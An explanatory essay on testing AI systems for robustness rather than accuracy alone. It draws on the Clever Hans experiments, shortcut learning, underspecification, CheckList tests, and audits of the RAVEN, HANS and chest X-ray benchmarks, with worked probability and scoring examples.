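# Testing AI Systems for Robustness Beyond Accuracy: Noise, Concept Variation and Larger Problems

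## What accuracy leaves out, and the three tests proposed to add

Robustness testing evaluates an artificial intelligence (AI) system by changing problems it can already solve and checking whether it still solves them. It supplements the usual measure, accuracy, which is the share of test problems a system answers correctly. This helps because a system can reach right answers in a way its testers never thought of, and its accuracy score won't reveal that. Psychologists in Berlin met the same problem in 1904 when they tested a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell proposed three kinds of change to test with: adding noise and irrelevant detail, expressing the same concept in another form, and making the problem larger or more complex.

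### Clever Hans

The horse's owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching Hans arithmetic with pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrot. Hans answered by tapping a forefoot. He appeared to add, multiply, read, spell, name dates and pick the wrong note out of a chord, even for strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined him and found no tricks.

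Von Osten's evidence was better than it sounds. Hans gave right answers to sums he had never practised, which von Osten took as proof that the horse understood numbers.

Oskar Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the experiments that settled the question that October and November. In the first test described in *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), he varied whether the questioner knew the answer, which could make no difference to a horse that calculates. Hans had to tap the number on a card. He got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. In one series, he tapped 14 times for an 8 that nobody could see and 8 times for an 8 that the questioner could see. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, so tiredness could not explain the failures.

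To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. Pfungst then repeated each problem, this time letting the questioners know the sum, and Hans got 29 of 31 right.

Something was therefore passing from questioner to horse, and Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders to test whether he needed to see the questioner. Hans was right on 89% of the 56 trials when he could certainly see the questioner, and on 6% (two answers) of the 35 when he certainly could not. In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, nobody could tell on 39 of the 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted such doubtful trials as trials without sight, so a control that only partly blocked the cue seemed to show that Hans did not need to see anyone.

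The cue was tiny. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then deliberately caused errors. He asked for 3 plus 4, held still until the count reached 14, and got 14 taps. Twenty-six trials of this sort came out the same way.

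More sums, however new or difficult, would never have exposed this, because a questioner who knew the answers gave the cue with every question. Animal researchers now call this the "Clever Hans effect", and *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes how some have built apparatus to keep experimenter and animal apart. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains of still having to review studies in which one person sets up the choice, watches the animal choose and records the result.

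Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote lecture at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, holds up Pfungst's controls as a model for testing AI. (She has the horse reading faces. Pfungst's trials point to the movement of the head, since Hans still stopped on time when the questioner's back was turned to him.)

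### Fixed test sets, shortcuts and contamination

The standard way to evaluate an AI system is similar to asking Hans more sums. Researchers choose a set of problems once and score every system on it. People in the field usually call this fixed test set and its scoring rules a benchmark. If a system answers $k$ of $N$ problems correctly, its accuracy is $k/N$.

A test's intended concept is the general idea or rule that its designers want a solver to use. For Hans's sums, it was addition. A shortcut is a strategy that gives right answers on the test without using the intended concept, such as watching the questioner's head, as Hans did.

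Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts slightly differently, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. This definition has the practical advantage that experimenters can look for shortcuts by testing under those conditions. Mitchell's definition depends on whether the strategy reflects the general ability that the test is meant to measure. In practice the two definitions cover much the same strategies, but a strategy that bypassed the intended concept and never failed would be a shortcut only by Mitchell's.

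Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. A contaminated system may recall the answers instead of working them out. Keeping the test problems secret is a worthwhile remedy, but a system can still exploit a cue that also appears in the secret problems. Von Osten ruled out rote memory by giving his horse sums it had not practised, but the horse could still get the answers from the questioner's head movements.

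### Mitchell's proposal, worked through on one small problem

Mitchell's 2021 paper reviews several decades of attempts to build machines that form abstractions and draw analogies. One of its closing recommendations is to "Evaluate systems on their robustness, not simply their accuracy." Robustness means how well performance holds up when a problem changes in ways that a solver that understands the concept could handle. Her example is the concept "monotonically increasing", which describes a sequence that only goes up.

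The example is easy to make exact. Take a row of items $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ and a feature $f$ that has a value for each item, such as its size. The row increases monotonically, in the strict sense, if

$$f(x_1) < f(x_2) < \dots < f(x_n).$$

Each of Mitchell's changes affects a different part of this definition. Noise alters things other than $f$. Concept variation swaps $f$ for another feature. Scaling raises $n$ or makes each $x_i$ more complicated.

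A solver sees two rows of four black circles and has to choose the row that follows the rule. The diameters are 1, 2, 3 and 4 centimetres in row A, and 4, 2, 3 and 1 in row B. Three different solvers would all pick row A and score 100%: one that understands the concept, one that only checks whether the last circle is bigger than the first, and one that looks for the row with more black ink at its right-hand end.

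**Noise.** This test adds random colours to the circles and scatters small identical triangles along both rows, including at the ends. The triangles are distractors, which are added information that has no bearing on the answer. Row A is still correct, but the solver that compares the first shape with the last now compares two identical triangles and has to guess.

**Concept variation.** This test replaces the circles with boxes of equal size that hold one, two, three and four dots, and then with equal squares in different shades of grey. The property that increases is then number or shade instead of size. If all the dots are the same size, more dots means more ink, just as larger circles did, and the ink-tracking solver passes without any notion of number. To prevent this, the dots should shrink enough as their number rises that the total ink falls, and the correct row of squares should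 run from dark to pale. The ink-tracking solver then wrongly picks row B.

Mitchell wants variations of a concept at different degrees of abstraction, and her discussion of the word "bridge" illustrates how abstract they can get. People who know what a bridge over a river is can easily understand the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song or bridging the gender gap.

**Larger instances.** Instance size is the number of elements, steps or constraints in a problem. If both rows have twelve circles, and row B is correct except for one swapped pair in the middle (…5, 7, 6, 8…), both rows end larger than they began, so comparing the first and last circles no longer tells them apart. The swap matters as much as the length, because if the circles in row B steadily shrank, the shortcut would work as well with twelve circles as with four.

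Longer rows also give a solver that has the concept more chances to make a mistake, a problem the other two changes mostly avoid. Checking four circles takes three comparisons between neighbours, and checking twelve takes eleven. Mitchell's later essay describes robustness in terms of variations that would not affect people's answers. That is a sensible standard for stray triangles, but applying it to long rows means testing people on those rows too, because people also make mistakes.

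The original proposal is one paragraph long. Mitchell gives no rule for how many variants to make, how to combine the scores, or how much a solver has to get right before a tester should credit it with the concept.

### Robustness without an attacker

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "robustness" for a different property, resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a system fail. For instance, someone might compute which small changes to a photograph's pixels will make a classifier mislabel it. Mitchell's introduction lists generalizing robustly and resisting adversarial inputs as separate abilities, a distinction worth keeping.

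A tester who follows Mitchell's proposal starts from the concept, decides which changes should be harmless, and reports how often the system handles them correctly, whereas an attacker starts from a particular system and searches for its worst case. A system could handle nearly every scattered triangle and longer row and still fail on one image that an attacker had tuned against it. Security engineers care a great deal about that failure, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the system usually relies on the concept, which is what "robustness" means from here on.

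### Two puzzle formats: Raven's matrices and ARC

Much of the research on concept variation uses two kinds of visual puzzles. The older is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a nonverbal intelligence test that John Raven created in the 1930s. Each problem is a 3×3 grid of figures with one square blank. The figures change along the rows and columns according to a pattern, such as a shape growing from left to right, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from eight candidates. Random guessing is right 12.5% of the time.

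One standard version of the test has only 60 problems, far too few to train a neural network, so researchers wrote programs to generate more. As Mitchell describes it, the Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM) corpus builds each problem from one to four triples, each naming a relation, a type of object and an attribute. A triple might specify that the size of the shapes increases along the row. The program fills in the other details and draws the picture. PGM has 1.2 million training problems and 200,000 test problems. Another group thought PGM's problems were too similar and built RAVEN, a more varied corpus of 70,000 problems. However, RAVEN's method of generating wrong answers left a shortcut in the answer choices.

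Mass-producing problems fits poorly with the purpose of the original test. People take Raven's test without extensive practice, and such practice would spoil it as a measure of general ability.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the second format, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), partly to prevent that kind of practice. An ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average), and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input to produce the whole output grid, and one wrong cell fails the task.

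One such rule is "objects fall down". Another, from Mitchell's essay, is roughly "extract the subgrid contained in the largest rectangle". The rules are meant to require only basic knowledge of objects, counting and simple geometry. Grids go up to 30×30 cells in ten colours. Systems that take text receive each grid as an array of digits, which are arbitrary labels for the colours (0 for black, 1 for blue and so on).

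The solver constructs the answer, so it has no answer choices to exploit, and even a 3×3 output grid can be filled in a billion ways. Mitchell thinks such tasks are likely to resist shortcuts better than multiple-choice tasks do. That seems right, although removing the answer choices doesn't rule out shortcuts based on the grids themselves.

Keeping test tasks secret has limits too. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor to the original corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in the same format. It reports that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 all used the same 100 hidden tasks and gave out an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score reveals a little about the tasks, and entrants can keep whatever changes to their programs raise it. For this reason, Mitchell had recommended in 2021 that hidden test sets also change over time.

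Her three changes carry over to ARC. For "objects fall down", a larger instance is easy to make with a bigger grid and more objects. For a variation, the objects could slide towards a coloured line instead of the bottom edge. Noise is harder to add, because a stray coloured cell might itself be an object that ought to fall. The example pairs are the solver's only guide to which cells are noise, so a tester who adds a decorative border to the new input also has to put one in the examples and show it staying in place. ConceptARC, a later collection in the same format, groups its tasks by concept so that every concept comes with variations.

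## Why a fixed test set cannot separate a concept from a shortcut

All three solvers of the circle puzzle picked row A, and they would still have been tied after a hundred more puzzles of the same kind. If two strategies give the same answer to every problem a test's designers could have included, they will earn the same accuracy no matter how long the test is.

To make this exact, let $P$ be the distribution of test problems: which problems the designers' procedure can produce, and how often it produces each. Write $c(x)$ for the answer that the intended concept gives to a problem $x$, and $s(x)$ for the shortcut's answer. They disagree on a share

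$$\varepsilon = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,c(x) \neq s(x)\,]$$

of the problems, and their accuracies over $P$ can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the accuracies are equal, and going from a hundred test problems to a million only measures the shared figure more precisely. The two strategies can still disagree on every problem that $P$ never produces. For Hans, those were the questions to which nobody present knew the answer.

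If $\varepsilon$ is small but above zero, the test set still holds some evidence. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a set of 100 problems has a 63% chance of including at least one on which the strategies give different answers. A wrong answer there lowers the score by one point, just as a careless slip would, so a tester who looks only at overall accuracy will miss it.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the training pictures, based on shape, number of white pixels or position. Nothing in those pictures made shape a better rule than the other two. The network did well on new pictures generated the same way, but when the researchers broke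 the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, could not have learned the position rule, so the result depended partly on the network's design, which an accuracy score does not measure.

### Same score, different systems

Real training runs can also produce models that use different strategies but get the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) set out to show this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. Which model it returns is then more or less arbitrary.

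Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $N$ is the population, $S$ is the number of people still susceptible, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts reveal only that difference.

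Suppose one forecaster uses $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 4$, and another uses $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 10$. Both get a growth rate of 0.25 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the first forecast has about 15% of the population infected at the peak, and the second about 36%. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude. Measuring separately how long patients stay infectious would help the forecasters choose, but more early case counts wouldn't.

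The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. However, all 50 copies did badly on the pixelated photographs, and the average drop of 56 points is far larger than the differences between copies. Underspecification therefore explains those differences but not most of the drop.

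In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test set, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but doesn't follow from it. A copy that scored 0% answered every time that the second sentence followed from the first, as it would if it only checked for matching words.

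Guessing would have scored 50% on those pairs, so even the best copies did only modestly better than chance. The experiment shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can behave very differently, but not that any copy had mastered subjects and objects. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that found the better and worse copies in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of weight settings with low training error, separated by settings with higher error. This makes it more likely that the two groups had learned different strategies.

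ResNet-50 and BERT are small and old by 2026 standards, so the size of these gaps is not a guide to the size of the gaps in current models. The formal argument still applies to any system if testers know only its accuracy.

### What one answer is worth

Ordinary test items can provide little evidence of whether a system uses a concept or a shortcut. In an invented example, a system uses either the concept or a particular shortcut. It would get 95% of ordinary items right using the concept and 92% using the shortcut. On broken-cue items, where the shortcut's cue no longer points to the right answer, it would still get 95% right using the concept but only 25% using the shortcut, the same as guessing among four choices.

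The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the system uses the concept, divided by its probability if the system uses the shortcut. For 95 right answers on 100 ordinary items, it comes to

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.92}\right)^{95}\left(\frac{0.05}{0.08}\right)^{5} \approx 2.0.$$

A single right answer on a broken-cue item favours the concept by a factor of $0.95/0.25 = 3.8$, which makes it better evidence for the concept than the whole set of 100. A wrong answer on such an item favours the shortcut by a factor of $0.75/0.05 = 15$.

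A tester who at first thinks the shortcut is ten times as likely as the concept would still think it five times as likely after the 100 ordinary items. Four right answers on broken-cue items would then move the odds to about 40 to 1 in favour of the concept.

The evidence from a large ordinary test set depends entirely on the score we assume for a shortcut-user. If that score is 92%, a system that gets 950 of 1,000 ordinary items right raises the ratio to about 1,000. If it is 95%, the ratio is exactly 1 for any number of items. In practice nobody knows the score in advance. The result for broken-cue items depends much less on the assumed score. Even if the shortcut-user got 40% of them right, one right answer would favour the concept by a factor of 2.4.

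Multiplying the ratio for each new item assumes that the items are independent. Twenty sentences from one template may count as closer to one independent item than to twenty, because a system that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the rest.

More seriously, the ratio compares the concept with only one named shortcut. Making the stars and moons vary in size would defeat a system that counts white pixels, but a system that looks at position would be unaffected. Testers can only control for cues they have thought of. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes an example from research on infants. A 2007 study found that infants preferred a puppet that had helped another up a hill to one that had pushed it down. The experimenters had controlled for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement. In 2012 another group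 noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both scenes, infants chose the two puppets equally often. The original study's first author disputed that result, but in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology and recommend that, by default, researchers not credit a system with a high-level ability in such cases if shortcut learning can adequately explain the result. This is a sensible starting point, but the likelihood ratio is more useful once there are results to weigh, because it can also provide evidence for the concept.

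### Changes that should and should not alter the answer

A tester who breaks a cue has to know the right answer for the changed input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to organise such tests, called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. It covers three types of test, with examples mostly from sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral.

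An invariance test edits an input in a way that should not change the answer. In a tweet to an airline about flying to Cuba, for example, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" should not affect the sentiment. In late 2019, swapping place names like this changed the prediction of Google's commercial classifier in 20.8% of cases.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. When the researchers added negative phrases like this one, Google's classifier failed 34.6% of the time and Microsoft's 0.8%. Neither type of test needs labelled data, because the tester only compares two predictions.

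A minimum functionality test is a small set of simple problems with known answers that test one behaviour. One set used sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which a model should classify as positive or neutral. BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, had similar accuracies on the standard test set (92.7% and 94.8%), but BERT failed 84.8% of these sentences and RoBERTa failed 7.2%.

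The contrast was even sharper when the models judged whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. BERT and RoBERTa had nearly the same accuracy, 91.1% and 91.3%. One test paired a question about someone's life before becoming an agent with the same question about life after becoming one. BERT called every such pair duplicates, while RoBERTa called none duplicates.

Testers need changes that alter the answer as well as changes that don't, because a program that labels every tweet "negative" would pass every invariance test. CheckList's question pairs include both sorts. "Is Nicole related to Heather?" means the same with the names reversed, but "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" does not. RoBERTa got every pair of both sorts wrong, so it can't have been giving the same answer each time.

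In Mitchell's puzzle, scattering triangles along both rows should leave the answer unchanged (an invariance test), but exchanging the two rows should change it from A to B. Concept variations and larger instances are often new problems whose answers the tester has to work out from the concept.

Geirhos and colleagues want a good test to depart clearly from the training distribution and have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out asking a classifier to name the object in a picture of white noise. They also want most current models to struggle with the test. That helps researchers decide where to spend their time, but it doesn't affect whether the test is valid. If testers keep only the changes that models fail on, their results will make the models look less robust than they are.

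### Measuring robustness

Suppose a system attempts four versions of a problem set: the original, one with added noise, one that varies the concept and one with larger problems. The scores below are invented.

| | Original | Noise | Concept variation | Larger instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| Absolute drop | – | 9 points | 18 points | 27 points |
| Relative drop | – | 10% | 20% | 30% |

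If $a_0$ is the accuracy on the originals and $a_1$ the accuracy on a changed version, the absolute drop is $a_0 - a_1$ and the relative drop is $(a_0 - a_1)/a_0$. The two measures can rank systems differently. A system that falls from 40% to 22% has the same absolute drop as one that falls from 90% to 72%, but its relative drop is 45% instead of 20%. Reporting both drops with the original accuracy is best, because a weak system can have a small drop only because its original accuracy was low, and contamination can enlarge a drop by raising the score on the originals.

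The worst-group score is the lowest accuracy in any group of problems that share some feature. Here, grouping by version, it is 63%. This score can reveal a serious weakness that a good average would hide, but the lowest of several scores tends to be low partly by chance, especially if some groups are small. D'Amour and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on different skin types, so they shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation chance alone would produce. The copies varied no more than chance could easily explain for one type, with 437 images, but for another, with 798 images, they varied more than in all but about 3% of shuffles. Even that result is only suggestive because the team made this comparison for four skin types, and they present it as exploratory.

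Averages for each version do not reveal whether the system fails the same problems every time. All-variants accuracy does. It is the share of problems for which a system solves every tested variant. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 when the system solves variant $j$ of problem $i$ and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ problems with $m$ variants each,

$$A_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}.$$

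This score can only fall as testers add variants, even if the system is merely a little careless. The independence baseline gives a point of comparison. It is the all-variants accuracy to expect if successes on the variants were statistically independent, which is the product of the separate accuracies:

$$B = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_m.$$

If the original counts as one of the variants, the example gives $0.90 \times 0.81 \times 0.72 \times 0.63$, or about 33%. The true figure could be from 6% to 63%, depending on how the failures overlap.

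A score above the baseline means that successes cluster on the same problems. This might be because the system has the concept in some cases and not in others, but it also happens whenever some problems are easier. Clustering was strong in McCoy and colleagues' data, although they tested copies of a model rather than variants of a problem. If each copy independently had about an 84% chance of getting an item right, the chance that all 100 would get it right would be roughly 1 in 40 million. In fact, all 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary items right.

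A score below the baseline is rarer and can point to a specific shortcut. If a solver always picks row A, and the tester presents each puzzle twice with the rows exchanged the second time, the solver gets exactly one version of each puzzle right, so its all-variants accuracy is zero. If row A is correct in half the originals, the solver's accuracy on each version is about 50%, which makes the baseline 25%.

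### When a failure does not mean that the concept is missing

Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is meant to reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to AI. Native English speakers know the grammar of their language, but they sometimes say "I swimmed" and lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses because their memory and attention are limited.

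Two of Firestone's examples show how to investigate a failure. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used a test that needs no hand control, showing babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky sign language instead, and he still failed to learn its grammar. With the most obvious obstacle removed, his failure was better evidence that he lacked the ability.

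Hu and Frank (2024) ran a comparable experiment in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. A task demand is a difficulty in a test that is unrelated to the ability under study. They tested 13 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. To test grammar, they asked each model whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs" was more correct. They also checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, which doesn't require it to understand a question. To test analogies, they had models complete a pattern of digits, then compared the probabilities the models gave to a fixed list of answers.

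The less demanding method generally produced better scores, and its advantage was usually larger for smaller models. The link with size was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, but not for a set of trick questions. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none had been further trained to act as an assistant. Since the gap tended to shrink with size, a leading model in 2026 probably has little trouble understanding a question about grammar. Other demands may still matter, such as solving problems with many steps, where small errors compound.

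The trick questions also show that an easier format can be misleading. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. For the easier format, Hu and Frank compared only the probabilities of these two answers. Small models gave slightly more probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but much more to other, stranger answers. They therefore got credit for reasoning on questions they would probably have got wrong if they had answered freely.

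A scoring rule can also require something the model wasn't trained to do. In the CheckList experiments, BERT failed 94.6% of simple neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." But it had been trained on only positive and negative sentiment labels, and the testers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one-third and two-thirds. Much of the failure may come from the lack of a neutral option.

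The likelihood example shows how much a demand like this weakens the evidence. Suppose broken-cue items are also confusingly worded, so that a concept-user gets only 40% of them right, while a shortcut-user still gets 25%. A wrong answer now favours the shortcut by a factor of $0.75/0.60 = 1.25$ instead of 15. To check for this, testers can use a task that makes the same demand but doesn't require the concept. If a system can't copy out a row of twelve circles correctly, its failure to say whether the row increases is very weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

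Testers can also expect too much of a system that has the concept. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. People also make mistakes when the task changes in some ways, such as when rows get longer, so the 95% assumed for a concept-user in the likelihood example should be lower for those changes.

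### When a pass does not mean that the concept is there

A system may pass a test because its training included the change the tester made. Geirhos and colleagues report that altering training data to block particular shortcuts has worked, for instance in making image classifiers rely less on texture. This improvement is enough for someone who only needs a classifier to cope with odd textures, but passing such a test is weaker evidence that the system has learned the concept. If the researchers had trained their network on stars and moons in random positions, it could have passed every test of position by counting white pixels.

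In the likelihood example, suppose training on broken-cue items raises a shortcut-user's score on them from 25% to 90%. A right answer then favours the concept over the shortcut by a factor of only $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.06. The broken-cue items now behave like ordinary items, so the argument about fixed test sets applies to them too. Published robustness tests are especially vulnerable to this, because developers can generate as many training examples of the same change as they like.

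Even when a system passes a test with a new kind of change, the result doesn't show which mechanism it used. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary for it. Earlier researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback connections, but the paper's experiments indicate that such connections might not be needed. A tester who infers from a pass that a system must work as people do could likewise be mistaking a sufficient mechanism for a necessary one. One further check is to ask the system to state its rule.

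The best protection against training on the test is to invent the change after the system's training data ends and keep it unpublished until the test is over. But testers often can't confirm when the training data ends. Hu and Frank found no public training cutoff date even for Gemma and Mistral, two openly available model families, and had to assume that the cutoff came before the models were published.

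## Shortcuts found by auditing benchmarks and systems in use

An audit looks for shortcuts in an existing test set or trained system. Auditors can withhold part of the input and measure the remaining accuracy, test a system on data from a new place, or inspect which features of the input drive its output. Each method can prove that a particular shortcut exists but can't rule out others, because it exposes only certain kinds of cue.

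### The answer choices in RAVEN

The shortcut in RAVEN's matrix puzzles is simple enough to apply by hand. Mitchell explains that the program made each of a puzzle's seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the right answer. Here is an invented example with eight answers.

| Answer | Shape | Shade | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | triangle | black | large |
| 2 | pentagon | black | small |
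| 3 | pentagon | white | large |
| 4 | square | black | large |
| 5 | pentagon | black | large |
| 6 | pentagon | grey | large |
| 7 | circle | black | large |
| 8 | pentagon | black | medium |

Five of the figures are pentagons, six are black and six are large, so the vote picks the large black pentagon. This is answer 5, the correct one, and finding it didn't require the puzzle. The vote also works on almost any set made this way. If $k$ wrong answers have a changed shape, the other $8-k$ answers keep the right one. Each changed shape appears only once, since otherwise two answers would be identical. So the right shape is the most common unless all seven wrong answers change the shape.

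Hu, Ma and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, trained an image classifier on the eight answer choices alone, and it got about 90% right. With the whole puzzle, college students got about 84% and the best network in the original RAVEN paper got 60%. This is partial-input testing, in which a system has to answer with part of each problem missing. Because the intended concept is a pattern in the matrix, a network that never saw the matrix can't have used it.

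The result does not show that every network tested on RAVEN used the majority-vote shortcut. One network in the original comparison received all the answer choices but scored only 15%, barely above the 12.5% expected from guessing, so it evidently got almost no useful information from them.

Hu and colleagues then built a repaired corpus, Impartial-RAVEN, with a more complex way of generating wrong answers. A repair can work by making the vote a tie. For example, if the eight answers are every combination of pentagon or triangle, black or white, and large or small, each value gets four votes. Some networks that had done well on RAVEN did much worse on the repaired corpus, probably because they had relied on the answer choices. Mitchell doubts that the repair removed every bias, and a tied vote only rules out the voting shortcut.

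### Word overlap in language inference

The 100 copies of BERT learned a task called natural language inference, which is to judge whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, cite two earlier studies in which systems that saw only the hypothesis did far better than chance. But a hypothesis-only test can't detect a shortcut that depends on comparing the two sentences, and McCoy and colleagues suspected three of those:

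- **Lexical overlap:** the premise implies any sentence made from its words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" would imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise implies any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

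The training data gave good reason to suspect that models would learn the lexical overlap shortcut. MNLI, a standard collection, has 392,702 training pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer in 2,158 of them and the wrong one in only 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not" and keep the shortcut.

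The researchers therefore wrote HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The shortcuts give the right answer on half the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers trained four models of the time on MNLI and tested them on both MNLI and HANS. The three right-hand columns below show accuracy on the HANS pairs where the shortcut is wrong. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

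| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the pairs where the shortcut is right, every model scored at least 93% in every column. If the sentences had just been hard, the models would have made more errors on these pairs too, as people did. Online workers got 75% of the pairs right when the premise implied the hypothesis and 77% when it didn't. Three linguists averaged 97% overall.

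Decomposable Attention scores 72% on MNLI even though it has no information about word order and so cannot distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor". A system can evidently get most of the MNLI test right without using information about who did what to whom.

McCoy and colleagues also tried a remedy. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all three kinds of pair. To see whether it had only memorised the templates, they retrained it with some templates left out. It then got every withheld subject–object swap right, but did badly on passive sentences. When the premise implied the hypothesis in every passive training pair, BERT got 0% on passives where the premise didn't imply the hypothesis. When the researchers reversed this, it got 0% again. The added data had apparently taught BERT a new shortcut, which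 was to give one fixed answer to passive sentences.

### Chest X-rays from another hospital

The best-known cases of shortcuts found by testing models at different sites come from medical imaging. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

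A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Much of the higher figure came from telling the two hospitals apart, since pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where this shortcut can't help, the model's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

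A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

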